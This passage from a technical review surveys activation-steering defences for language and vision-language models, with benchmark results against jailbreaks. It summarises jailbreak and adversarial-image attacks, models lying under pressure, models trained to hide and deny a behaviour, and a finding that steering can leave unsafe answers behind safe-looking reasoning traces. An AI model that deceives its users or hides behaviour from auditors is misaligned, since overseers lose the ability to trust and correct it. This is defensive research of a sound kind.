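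The main test used 1,100 jailbreak prompts that assign the model a harmful persona. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. Capping reduced harmful responses from Qwen and Llama by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues appear to have picked the best layers and limits on these same tests, so results on new prompts could be somewhat worse. The four capability tests also do not measure over-refusal. Ordinary steering along the axis slightly increased refusals in some models, although most steered answers engaged with the question and redirected it to something harmless.

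A normal range in English may also be wrong for other languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed the axis for Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. Its cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. The average activation for ordinary answers was above the English floor in English but below it in all 30 other languages. Capping at that floor would therefore alter normal conversations in those 30 languages, most of all in those with little text online. The comparison covers only activations, so it does not show how much worse the answers would become.

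The steering direction transfers across languages better than the limit does. Yoo and colleagues tested ordinary steering in nine languages against a jailbreak that asks the model to play an amoral character. Strong steering towards the assistant end of the axis reduced the share of responses that gave clearly harmful help from 51.1% to 22.9%. Using each language's own axis instead of the English one improved the result by at most a couple of percentage points. An operator could probably keep the English direction and recalibrate only the limit for each language.

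### Several kinds of harm in one prompt

One request can involve several kinds of harm, and a vector that suppresses one of them may leave the others. Wang and colleagues give the example of a request about suicide with a firearm. When they steered with contrastive activation addition or AdaSteer, the answer began with crisis support but then discussed the lethality of gunshot wounds.

Their method, CAM-Steer, estimates the risk separately for seven categories of harm, including self-harm, violence and privacy. For each category *k* the developers average the activations of safe examples and of unsafe ones, then scale both averages to length 1. The code scales the activation of a new prompt in the same way and computes

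m(k) = z·u(k) − z·s(k)

where *z* is the scaled activation, u(k) the unsafe average and s(k) the safe one. The larger m(k) is, the closer the prompt is to the unsafe examples. The code converts m(k) into a risk score from 0 to 1, using a starting point that leaves most safe examples at 0. It then combines the categories' safety directions, weighted by their risk scores, into one direction *d*.

Instead of adding *d*, CAM-Steer rotates the activation towards it:

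h' = |h| (cos θ · z + sin θ · d)

The code makes *d* perpendicular to *z*, so the activation keeps its length. The angle θ is the highest risk score multiplied by a weighted average of the categories' maximum angles. For example, if violence has a risk score of 0.8 and a maximum of 30°, and self-harm has a score of 0.4 and a maximum of 15°, the weighted average is 25° and the rotation is 0.8 × 25° = 20°. If all the scores are 0, the activation doesn't change. The code edits the activation once, at the last token of the prompt.

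Wang and colleagues ran CAM-Steer and earlier methods on the same prompts, so their results are the most useful comparison of these designs. The table gives the share of prompts that led to a harmful response. SafeSteer, another method with one direction per category, had an advantage because it was given the correct category.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 1,400 harmful prompts | Qwen3-8B, 628 prompts with several harms |
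|---|---|---|
| No steering | 27.6% | 16.7% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 12.9% | 18.3% |
| Conditional steering | 30.9% | 14.7% |
| AdaSteer | 20.6% | 15.0% |
| SafeSteer | 18.2% | 12.7% |
| CAM-Steer | 7.3% | 11.2% |

Conditional steering made Llama slightly less safe, whereas Lee and colleagues reported large gains. This may be partly because they mostly started from models that refused far fewer harmful prompts, and because they counted refusals instead of harmful content. Researchers may also tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. Even so, the table suggests that a condition vector that works on one model and set of prompts may need a lot of recalibration for another.

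CAM-Steer largely preserved performance on six benchmarks of general ability and over-refusal. It altered none of the benchmark prompts on Qwen3-8B, 3.78% on Llama and 16.17% on Gemma-2-9B, where the edits were mostly small. The risk scores are only moderately accurate. A prompt that involves a given category of harm scores higher for that category than a prompt that doesn't about 74% to 86% of the time, depending on the category.

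The rotation may matter more than the harm categories. Replacing rotation with addition raised Llama's rate of harmful responses from 7.3% to 16.5%, while using one detector and one direction for all harms raised it to 12.1%. Switching to addition was also the worse of the two changes on Qwen and Gemma. A simpler method with rotation but no categories might therefore keep much of the benefit.

### Steering towards honesty

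Steering can protect behaviours other than refusal. Herbster and colleagues used it to stop models from lying, making a separate steering decision for each token.

Herbster and colleagues began with 50 scenarios in which the system prompt tells the model that it made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. The affected user then asks about it. Each scenario has two versions, which differ only in whether the system prompt ends by telling the model to report truthfully or to deflect. The researchers averaged the activations over each answer and trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to separate honest answers from dishonest ones. The classifier provides both a direction and a boundary between the two groups. In Llama-3.3-70B, the direction is close to the difference between the two groups' mean activations.

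They compared three ways to use the direction. Here ρ is the token's position along the direction, *m* is the boundary and v̂ is the direction scaled to length 1.

- Fixed steering adds the same vector to every token.
- Target steering moves any token with ρ < m to a set position *s* in the honest range, by adding (s − ρ)v̂.
- Mirror steering moves any token with ρ < m across the boundary in proportion to its distance from it, by adding 2α(m − ρ)v̂. With α = 1, the token ends up as far on the honest side as it began on the dishonest side.

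Target and mirror steering differ most for borderline tokens. With m = 0, s = 5 and α = 1, a token at −3 moves 8 units under target steering and 6 under mirror steering. A token at −0.1 moves 5.1 units under target steering but 0.2 under mirror steering.

In 112 new scenarios, another model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for honesty and for coherence, meaning fluency and structure:

| Condition | Llama-3.3-70B honesty | Llama-3.3-70B coherence | Qwen3.6-27B honesty | Qwen3.6-27B coherence |
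|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest prompt, no steering | 93 | 95 | 94 | 95 |
| Dishonest prompt, no steering | 24 | 94 | 31 | 94 |
| Dishonest prompt, fixed steering | 75 | 89 | 80 | 93 |
| Dishonest prompt, target steering | 77 | 87 | 66 | 92 |
| Dishonest prompt, mirror steering | 62 | 89 | 54 | 93 |

All three methods recovered much of the lost honesty with a small loss of coherence. The results of the capability tests on Llama were much worse. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, fell from 82.2% without steering to 78.9% with mirror steering and 65.8% with target steering. Fixed steering lowered it by about 13 points. When a judge compared the steered model's answers to everyday requests with the unsteered model's, mirror steering won about 42% of the time and the other two methods about 9%, where 50% would mean no change. The answers were evidently still fluent, which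 is all the coherence score measures, but much less useful.

Target steering did badly on Llama because many of the model's activations for neutral text fall near or below the honesty boundary, so the code treated them as dishonest and moved them a long way. Target steering did not cause this damage on Qwen, and Llama's MMLU score fell only about 4 points when the method was used to restore compassion under a prompt that told the model to be dismissive. A selective method therefore protects ordinary answers only if the boundary is in the right place, which the operator has to check with neutral prompts.

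The timing of the edit also mattered. The scores in the table come from steering every token, including the prompt. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the answer, honesty on Llama reached just 38 to 42. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from weakening the effect of the dishonest instructions before the model starts writing. In longer, five-turn tests, all three methods kept the model honest, but fixed steering caused the most repetition.

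They then tried the same vector in three settings where Llama-3.3-70B had an incentive to deceive. The first put the model under direct pressure to lie, using their own scenarios and MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. The share of honest answers rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with target steering, 77.1% with fixed steering and 75.5% with mirror steering.

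Herbster and colleagues tested steering in Among Us, a game in which hidden impostors must lie to the other players to win. Nobody told the model to deceive, and only the impostors were steered. The honest players' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with target steering and to 80% with mirror steering. The researchers attribute this to the impostors' honesty rather than worse play, because they say these methods do not measurably harm capability. That is hard to accept for target steering, which lowered the same model's MMLU score by 16 points with the same vector, so the 80% from mirror steering is the safer estimate of the effect of honesty alone.

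The third setting was AuditBench, a benchmark of models trained to have a hidden behaviour and deny it when asked. An investigating AI agent discovered the behaviour in 42% to 44% of cases without steering and in 83% to 91% when it could steer the model towards honesty. The success rate with the benchmark's original honesty-steering tool was only 35% to 39%, so the choice of examples and the way of applying the vector make a large difference. Losing some general ability also matters less in this setting, since the developer is inspecting the model and not serving customers.

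Honesty steering can make a model more honest but leave some of its other bad behaviour in place. Herbster and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice, which made 40.7% of its answers on a broader test misaligned. Target steering with the vector from the original model raised the fine-tuned model's MASK score from 46.2% to 79.4%, well above the original model's 56.3%. However, 24.2% of its answers on the broader test were still misaligned with target steering, and 20.8% with mirror steering.

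### Steering the reasoning trace

A reasoning model can write harmful material in its trace and then refuse in its answer, so anyone who can read the trace still gets the material. In one example from *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026), GLM-Z1-9B declined to help poison someone, but its trace had already covered dosage and how to avoid detection.

Li and colleagues ran 15 reasoning models on 41,000 prompts each. Two of these models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Flash 3, also scored every reasoning trace and answer from 1 to 5 for violations of 20 safety principles, such as preventing physical harm and protecting privacy. Traces scored worse on average than answers in all 15 models. The largest gap was only about 0.03 points because most outputs were harmless, so the concern is a small number of serious cases.

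Their remedy, adaptive multi-principle steering, is similar to CAM-Steer but has one direction for each of the 20 principles. For principle *k*, the code computes the distances from the prompt's activation to the average safe example and the average unsafe example:

g(k) = |h − safe average| − |h − unsafe average|

If g(k) exceeds a set margin, the activation is closer to the unsafe examples, and the code adds that principle's unsafe-to-safe vector. If several principles pass this test, the code adds all their vectors at the same strength. The best version did this once, at the last layer, before the model began its trace. No later layer processes the edit, so it probably works mainly by changing how the trace begins.

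The table gives the number of outputs with a serious violation before and after steering. One test set has about 2,000 prompts from the same sources as the training examples, and the other has about 2,000 from different sources.

| Model | Test prompts | Unsafe traces | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | same sources | 551 → 390 | 587 → 489 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | same sources | 354 → 197 | 360 → 203 |
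| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | same sources | 237 → 54 | 212 → 161 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | new sources | 336 → 158 | 425 → 342 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | new sources | 598 → 370 | 632 → 348 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | new sources | 322 → 120 | 314 → 163 |

Steering helped in every case, including on prompts from new sources, but hundreds of unsafe outputs remained. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model kept 97.7% of its average accuracy on tests of reasoning, mathematics and general knowledge. The smaller DeepSeek model lost more on the reasoning test, and MiMo also lost more accuracy. These tests do not measure whether the models refused more harmless requests. The comparisons cover only unsteered models and variants of the same method, so it is unclear how the method would rank against CAM-Steer or AdaSteer.

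The variants do support testing each principle before steering. On a separate set of prompts, the full method, which includes this test, cut the smaller DeepSeek model's unsafe rate from 60% to 15%. Adding all 20 vectors to every prompt without testing cut it by only 5 percentage points. For the larger model, the reductions were 40 points with the test and 25 without it. All these rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests that the set was small. Raising the steering strength from 2.0 to 2.5 undid part of the gain. Repeating the edit over consecutive tokens sometimes produced degenerate text that the judges still scored as safe.

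Steering a model this way could also remove some of the warning signs that an operator looks for in its traces. On prompts from the same sources as the training examples, steering removed 77% of MiMo's unsafe traces but only 24% of its unsafe answers. That left 54 unsafe traces and 161 unsafe answers, so at least 107 unsafe answers followed a trace that looked safe. Before steering, MiMo had produced more unsafe traces than unsafe answers.

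## Steering models that take images

A vision-language model that refuses "How to make a bomb?" may answer "How to make this product?" when the user attaches a picture of a bomb. The requests mean the same thing, but the second contains no dangerous words, and the model's language component learned to refuse from text. Researchers have proposed two explanations for this failure, and each has led to a steering method. One is that an image moves the activations towards those of harmless requests, and the other is that the model attends too little to the dangerous part of the image.

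### What an image does to the activations

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, studied the first explanation in LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. They collected safe and unsafe requests with images, and made a text version of each by replacing the image with a caption. At each layer they trained a linear classifier to tell safe requests from unsafe ones using the last token's activation. In the middle layers its accuracy was about 90% on the text versions but about 65% on the image versions. When they trained the classifier on text and applied it to image requests, it labelled about 95% of the safe requests as safe, but also about 70% of the unsafe ones.

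The image-induced shift is the average activation of the image versions minus that of the text versions. Its cosine similarity with the direction from unsafe to safe text requests was above 0.7 for requests that got past the model's safety training and below 0.2 for those that did not. Even blank images shifted activations towards the safe side, which fits the earlier finding that a blank image made LLaVA-1.5 give more harmful answers.

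The shift is probably only part of the explanation. If images moved all activations by the same amount, safe and unsafe image requests would stay as far apart as their text versions, and a classifier trained on image requests would separate them just as well. That classifier reached only 65% accuracy, which suggests that the activations also contain less usable information about whether a request is unsafe.

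Weak attention could explain that loss. In the experiment with pictures of ordinary objects and weapons, Park and colleagues measured how well LLaVA-1.5-7B's activations separated the two groups. Their measure, the Fisher discriminant ratio, compares the distance between two groups with the spread inside them. With one number per prompt it is

(m₁ − m₂)² / (v₁ + v₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the group means and v₁ and v₂ the variances. Means of 0 and 2 with variances of 1 give a ratio of 2, but with variances of 4 the ratio falls to 0.5 and the groups overlap much more.

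A safety instruction alone did not raise the ratio. Adding the short image description drew more attention to the object, and with the description in place, the safety instruction separated the groups further. Removing the image but keeping the description lowered the ratio, so the image still contributed. The experiment doesn't settle whether weak attention causes the failure, because the description also states the danger in words, which the language model already handles well.

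### Removing the shift

ShiftDC, the method that Zou and colleagues propose, uses a caption to estimate how dangerous the request would look without the shift. It works in four steps:

1. The model writes a caption of the image, with the user's request as a guide.
2. The code runs the model on the original request and on the version with the caption in place of the image, and records the last-token activations *v* and *t*.
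3. It computes the shift for this request, m = v − t.
4. It removes the part of the shift that lies along the safety direction *s*, which points from unsafe to safe text requests, and passes the result to the later layers:

v' = v − ((m·s)/|s|²) s

Suppose *s* = (1, 0), the caption version has the activation (−2, 1) and the image version has (1, 4). The shift from caption to image is (3, 3), and its part along *s* is (3, 0). Subtracting that part from the image activation gives (−2, 4). The first entry now matches the caption version, while the second still includes what the image added.

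The corrected activation always has the same component along *s* as the caption version's activation, so how dangerous the request appears depends on the caption. If the caption leaves out the weapon, the correction will probably fail.

The table shows results without and with ShiftDC. The MM-SafetyBench column uses images that combine a picture with written text. MM-Vet is a set of open-ended questions about images, and GPT-4 scores the answers.

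| Model | MM-SafetyBench attack success | FigStep attack success | MM-Vet score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.5% → 43.6% | 62.4% → 8.5% | 30.5 → 30.4 |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 69.7% → 46.2% | 28.7% → 9.2% | 33.9 → 33.7 |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 72.4% → 44.6% | 12.5% → 6.3% | 20.4 → 20.5 |
| Qwen-VL-7B | 76.4% → 46.1% | 25.3% → 8.4% | 40.9 → 39.7 |

The larger LLaVA-1.6-34B improved from 58.4% to 34.6% on MM-SafetyBench (lower is better). Keeping the image also clearly helped, as ECSO, an earlier defence that turns images into captions, lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's MM-Vet score to 25.4.

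The roughly 40% of MM-SafetyBench answers still counted as harmful with ShiftDC probably overstates the actual harm. Zou and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, they give separate results for eight of the 13 scenarios, including illegal activity and malware, where the average fell from 53% to 10%. Given the overall average, the other five must have stayed near 97%. Either ShiftDC has no effect on those five scenarios, or many of the answers were harmless but were counted as harmful because they contained no listed refusal phrase.

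### Setting the strength from an estimate of risk

Risk-Adaptive Steering, which Park and colleagues published in October 2025 and now call MoRAS, also has the model describe the image first. It uses the description to estimate how risky the request is, then steers the model in proportion to that risk as it answers the original request.

The code puts a safety instruction and the description in front of the request and has the model generate three tokens. It compares the probabilities of these tokens with those of a typical refusal, which the developers obtain beforehand from 50 unsafe text requests. Earlier tokens count more, because refusals usually show in the first few words. The comparison gives a cosine similarity *S*, and the code turns it into a risk score between 0 and 1:

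r = σ(α(S − S₀))

Here σ is an S-shaped function with σ(0) = 0.5, S₀ is the average similarity over 100 calibration examples, and α sets how steeply the score rises.

The code then discards the three tokens and returns to the original request, without the instruction or the description. For each of the first three tokens of the real answer, it changes the last layer's activation *h* to

h' = h + r(μ − h)

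where μ is the average activation for that token position in a refusal. A risk of 0.25 moves the activation a quarter of the way to the refusal average, and a risk of 1 moves it all the way. No layer comes after this edit, so it affects the answer only through the choice of those three tokens. At high risk the method in effect writes the start of a refusal and lets the model continue.

Park and colleagues tested it with a safety classifier as the judge. SPA-VL covers many kinds of harmful image request. The "Altered images" column covers pictures whose pixels an optimiser has changed to suppress refusals.

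| Model | SPA-VL | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench | Altered images | MM-Vet score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 47.2% → 7.6% | 59.3% → 2.8% | 40.1% → 2.6% | 43.1% → 14.3% | 30.5 → 30.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 15.1% → 1.2% | 22.0% → 3.4% | 26.1% → 0.6% | 37.1% → 1.4% | 52.8 → 50.8 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 12.5% → 2.5% | 52.4% → 0.6% | 33.1% → 0.4% | 20.3% → 2.9% | 48.7 → 46.9 |
| InternLM-XComposer-2.5 | 27.6% → 4.9% | 22.6% → 7.2% | 21.8% → 5.9% | 16.1% → 1.0% | 50.1 → 49.8 |

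Scores on GQA, ScienceQA and MME, three other benchmarks of ordinary image questions, hardly changed. Some other methods did slightly better on single tests but were less consistent. AutoSteer, a form of conditional steering for image models, cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate on SPA-VL to 8.3% but left it at 55.0% on FigStep. ETA, which checks a finished answer and revises it if necessary, reached 17.0% on SPA-VL and 7.8% on FigStep.

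Most of the safety gain comes from the rewritten request. When Park and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B answer the request with the safety instruction and description added, attack success was 7.1% on SPA-VL and 2.8% on FigStep, as good as the full method. But the MM-Vet score fell from 30.5 to 28.6, probably because the safety instruction made the model refuse too readily. Steering the original request restored the score. An operator who can only change the prompt could therefore get nearly all of the protection, but ordinary answers would be somewhat worse.

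### Leaving harmless activations unchanged

Both of these methods need a description of the image for every request. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, March 2026) introduced NullSteer, which instead builds the distinction between harmless and harmful inputs into the edit.

The idea relies on the fact that activations are vectors with many entries, and a set of harmless ones usually does not extend in every direction. If all of them have a zero in the third entry, for instance, an edit that depends only on that entry will not change them, however strong it is. The directions at right angles to every harmless activation form the null space, and projecting an activation onto the null space keeps only the part that lies along those directions.

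Suppose two harmless prompts have the activations (2, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0). The only direction at right angles to both is (0, 0, 1), so the projection *P* sets the first two entries to zero and keeps the third. Suppose also that the refusal shift is (1, −1, 0) for each unit of the third entry.

- A new harmless prompt has the activation (4, 1, 0). Its projection is (0, 0, 0), so the edit is zero and the activation stays (4, 1, 0).
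- A harmful prompt has the activation (4, 1, 2). Its projection is (0, 0, 2), so the edit is 2 × (1, −1, 0) and the activation becomes (6, −1, 2).

The edit changes the first two entries of the harmful activation, even though harmless prompts also use those entries. The edit can go in any direction because the null space only limits what can trigger it.

In a real model, the formula is

h' = h + λAPh

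where *A* is a matrix that turns the projected activation into a shift towards refusal. The developers calculate *A* directly from activations on harmful prompts, by a form of least squares that also keeps the edit small. The formula for *A* includes a further term that should suppress directions the attack uses. As printed, it rewards edits that match those directions, so anyone who reimplements the method should check the sign.

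Real activations rarely have entries that are exactly zero, so Zhu and colleagues include in the null space directions in which harmless activations are almost zero. As a result, a harmless prompt can still trigger a small edit. In the example, (4, 1, 0.1) would become (4.1, 0.9, 0.1). The mathematical guarantee also covers only the harmless activations used to compute *P* and combinations of them. Zhu and colleagues report that scores on ordinary tasks level off at about eight examples, which can span at most eight of several thousand directions. For most harmless prompts, therefore, only tests can show whether NullSteer leaves the activations unchanged.

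The main tests used images altered by an optimiser. The table gives results for the attack with no limit on how much pixels could change. Higher XSTest scores mean better handling of safe prompts.

| Model | Attack success | MM-Vet score | XSTest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 53.6% → 7.3% | 19.4 → 21.1 | 87.6 → 87.8 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 53.6% → 10.3% | 32.6 → 31.2 | 98.0 → 98.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 76.4% → 13.3% | 49.1 → 49.0 | 73.6 → 74.5 |

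Scores on MMBench, another set of image questions, rose by less than one point in all three models. The advantage over ASTRA, a 2024 method that steers away from directions found in altered images, was only about two points of attack success, or about two of the 110 jailbreak prompts in the test.

An attacker who knows the defence does better against it. Zhu and colleagues optimised images to attack MiniGPT-4 with NullSteer in place, changing each pixel by up to 64 of 255 brightness levels. The attacks succeeded 19.3% of the time, compared with 13.6% when the attacker ignored the defence and 49.1% when there was no defence. NullSteer still helped considerably, but testing it only against attackers who don't know about it overstates the protection.

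The three papers do not directly compare ShiftDC, MoRAS and NullSteer, and their results come from different attacks and judges. MoRAS has the broadest evidence. NullSteer is the most attractive where a separate description step would be too slow, though its results provide little evidence about requests written into an image, as in FigStep.

### Configurable refusal, trained vectors and unsafe channels

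Operators may also want a model to refuse harmless requests outside its intended use. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering to Say No*, developed CR-VLM for this purpose. They found that weakly aligned image models often fail to follow an instruction to refuse, so comparing activations with and without the instruction gives a poor steering vector. They instead append a refusal such as "Sorry," to each forbidden request and record how the activations change. A small trained network then predicts the activation edit for each new request, and a gate is meant to block the edit for permitted requests.

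The tests of CR-VLM used questions from ScienceQA and MMMU, with some school subjects permitted and the rest forbidden. The models were LLaVA-1.5 at 7 and 13 billion parameters, Idefics3-8B and InstructBLIP-7B. By human count, models using CR-VLM refused 79.5% to 99.5% of forbidden questions and at most 10.5% of permitted ones. With a system prompt instead, they refused at most 28.5% of forbidden questions. These tests measure refusals by topic. They do not measure attack success rate or whether the answers to permitted questions were correct.

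Without a training penalty that keeps the edits for permitted and forbidden questions at right angles, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 80.5% to 100% of permitted questions. Yang and colleagues also warn that steering the later text tokens can override the image's influence. They add a training term that makes the edit change with the image, and removing it weakened refusals when the model received only an image.

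In *Activation Steering Meets Preference Optimization*, Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025) present SPO-VLM, which combines difference-in-means vectors from three datasets into one and then adjusts that vector by reinforcement learning. One reward favors non-toxic answers, and another is intended to preserve the model's use of the image. On Qwen2-VL-7B, the combined vector alone cut attack success on AdvBench, a set of harmful text requests, from 75.0% to 11.0%, and training the vector cut it further to 6.4%.

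On a second set of harmful requests, SPO-VLM reduced attack success from 73.5% to 3.2% for MiniGPT-4-13B, from 55.2% to 4.5% for Qwen2-VL-7B and from 74.0% to 12.2% for LLaVA-v1.5-13B. The effect on ordinary image tasks varied. MM-Vet scores changed from 32.6 to 31.1 for MiniGPT-4 and from 49.1 to 49.8 for Qwen2-VL, but LLaVA's fell from 28.6 to 20.2, so the reward for using the image evidently did not preserve performance on these tasks for every model.

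In *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models*, Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026) present CARE, a method unrelated to the guard-model system of the same name described earlier. They chose where to intervene by switching off one group of layers at a time and measuring how attack success changed. It rose most when they switched off layers 12 to 14 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and layers 16 to 18 in LLaVA-OneVision. Within LLaVA-OneVision's layers, the blocks of neurons mattered more than attention. Since switching off these parts made the model less safe, they seem to support refusal, so "unsafe channels" is a slightly misleading name for them.

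CARE then looks for directions along which activations vary much more for malicious inputs than for benign ones. It ranks directions by the ratio of the two variances, so a direction with variances of 9 and 1 (a ratio of 9) ranks above one with variances of 20 and 10 (a ratio of 2). The code removes the highest-ranking directions from the activation and adds back a little of a benign activation to limit the damage. It does this separately for directions found in image tokens and in text tokens, then blends the two results.

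Attack success on JailBreakV fell from 20.0% to 6.6% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 45.7% to 7.0% for LLaVA-OneVision. On MM-SafetyBench, it fell from about 36% to 9% for both models. The LLaVA improvement on JailBreakV is uncertain because another table in the same paper lists the starting rate as 22.0%. MM-Vet scores dropped by 5.7% for Qwen and 3.2% for LLaVA.

The defence needed both the image and the text directions. Without the image directions, Qwen's toxicity rate on altered images rose from 4.6% to 46.1%. Without the text directions, the success rate of JailBreakV attacks against it rose from 6.6% to 14.3%. A vector derived only from text prompts may therefore be a weak defence against attacks that alter an image's pixels.

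### When safety steering costs visual understanding

Published estimates of how much steering worsens answers to ordinary questions about images can differ greatly, even for the same method and model. The table gives the MM-Vet scores that two papers report before and after steering with ASTRA.

| Model | Zhu and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 19.4 → 20.6 | 32.6 → 17.7 |
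| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 32.6 → 30.6 | 28.6 → 14.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 49.1 → 48.7 | 49.1 → 48.7 |

The scores before steering already differ for MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, so the set-ups cannot have been the same. A lower benchmark score after steering could also mean either that the model uses the image less well or that it uses the image as before but declines to answer.

Gupta and Chakraborty tried to separate these possibilities in *When Safety Overrides Vision* (August 2026). They gave three models ordinary questions about images, with and without an instruction to decline whenever the answer was uncertain or not clearly visible. Because the instruction concerns uncertain evidence rather than harmful requests, the results may not carry over fully to jailbreak defences. Qwen3-VL-8B declined none of the questions in VQA-v2, a standard set of image questions, without the instruction and 32% with it.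 On POPE, which asks whether an object is present, it declined 56% with the instruction.

To test whether the image still mattered, researchers corrupted it and measured how much the logit of the answer's first token changed. The image still influenced the logit even when the model declined to answer, so they concluded that the model registers the image but withholds the answer. The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion, since the first token of a refusal can depend on the image without the model having the right answer available.

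Gupta and Chakraborty computed a refusal direction from the difference between declined and answered questions, then subtracted it while keeping the cautious instruction in place. On VQA-v2, this cut Qwen3-VL's refusals from 32% to 9% and raised its correct answers from 63% to 81%, so the model had been declining many questions it could answer correctly. On POPE, refusals fell from 56% to 1%, but wrong answers rose from 3% to 33%. More than half of the additional answers were wrong, so the model's caution had often been justified.

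Adding the refusal direction is closer to what a safety method does. The table shows its effect on VQA-v2, again with the cautious instruction.

| Model | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63% → 51% | 32% → 45% | 5% → 4% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 78% → 74% | 13% → 17% | 9% → 9% |
| Phi-3-Vision | 34% → 20% | 44% → 50% | 22% → 30% |

In Qwen and LLaVA, stronger refusal steering turned correct answers into refusals without adding wrong answers. The models were withholding answers they could have given, not ignoring the image. In Phi-3-Vision, however, wrong answers rose by eight points and refusals by only six, so steering seems to have damaged its use of the image or its answers more generally. Operators can tell which problem a model has by counting refusals and wrong answers separately. Excessive refusal may only require weaker steering on harmless prompts, while a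 rise in wrong answers suggests that steering is disturbing something the model needs to interpret the image.

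## How often steering misses its target

An attack success rate is an average over a test set, so it does not show how many answers steering made worse. Suppose steering cuts the number of harmful answers on 100 test prompts from 40 to 10. It may have corrected 30 answers and left the rest unchanged, or it may have corrected 38 and turned 8 safe answers into harmful ones. Studies that track each prompt separately find many such reversals, but they have mostly tested multiple-choice questions about a model's opinions and personality, not jailbreaks.

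### What an average hides

In these studies one answer to each question shows the target behaviour and the other does not. The researchers compute

m = logit of the answer that shows the behaviour − logit of the other answer

and take the change in *m* as the effect of steering. If the model can choose only between the two answers, the probability of the one that shows the behaviour is 1/(1 + exp(−m)).

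Suppose ten prompts all start at *m* = 0, so that both answers are equally likely. Steering raises *m* by 3 on six prompts, which increases the probability of the target behaviour from 50% to 95%. It lowers *m* by 1.5 on the other four, which reduces that probability from 50% to 18%. The average effect on *m* is (6 × 3 − 4 × 1.5)/10 = 1.2, so steering looks successful on average even though it backfires on four of the ten prompts.

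Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to study this variation prompt by prompt, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They applied contrastive activation addition to Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat on 40 datasets, most of them about a single trait or opinion. For each prompt, they tried seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the values of *m*. They call a prompt anti-steerable if the slope is negative, meaning that the vector has the opposite of the intended effect.

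Slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets almost half the prompts were anti-steerable, which is about the share expected from a vector with no consistent connection to the behaviour. In some datasets, such as one on whether the model prefers a small reward now to a larger one later, the prompts fell into two separate clusters. However, the anti-steerable count includes tiny reversals. A prompt that moves from m = 5 to m = 4 is counted, but the model still gives the desired answer 98% of the time.

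Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues randomised whether "A" or "B" marked the target answer in the training examples, so the vector should not have favoured either letter. Yet the model was easier to steer when the target answer was "B" in one dataset and when it was "A" in another. In some datasets the letter, or the choice between "Yes" and "No", explained much of the variation between prompts, while in others most of it remained unexplained.

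Behaviours that were hard to steer in Llama also tended to be hard to steer in Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.77 (1 would mean the same order in both). Switching models may therefore not help when steering fails. Vectors also worked somewhat less well when the prompt included instructions encouraging or discouraging the behaviour. They transferred best between prompts on which the unsteered model already behaved similarly. This is a problem for a safety method, because an operator mainly needs steering where the model would otherwise behave differently.

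### Seven ways to build the same vector

In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested whether better training prompts would fix the problem, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets of the same kind. They varied whether the training prompt already contained the answer, whether it began with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and whether it included five worked examples. They could use seven of the eight combinations, because without any of these features the two sets of prompts don't differ. They built each vector from 250 training examples and tested it on 500 new prompts.

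All seven types had a positive average effect and none was clearly best. With each of them, steering still moved a large share of the test prompts the wrong way, about a third overall. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis released in February 2026, gives the breakdown:

| Datasets | Average change in *m* | Prompts moved the wrong way |
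|---|---|---|
| Six most steerable | 2.12 to 3.15 | 9.5% to 22.5% |
| All 36 | positive for every prompt type | 29% to 43% |
| Six least steerable | negative for some prompt types | about half |

The ranges cover the seven prompt types. Steering backfired on roughly 10–20% of prompts even for the behaviours that respond best.

Pairs of vectors for the same behaviour, built from different prompt types, had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. They still tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets, which suggests that the difficulty depends more on the behaviour than on the wording of the training prompts. Their results matched much less on individual prompts, and vectors from some pairs of prompt types even tended to succeed on different prompts. More data would probably not help, since most vectors had almost stopped changing direction by 150 examples.

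### Two properties that predict success

Braun found two properties of the training activations that predict which behaviours an operator can steer. Both are available before anyone steers the model.

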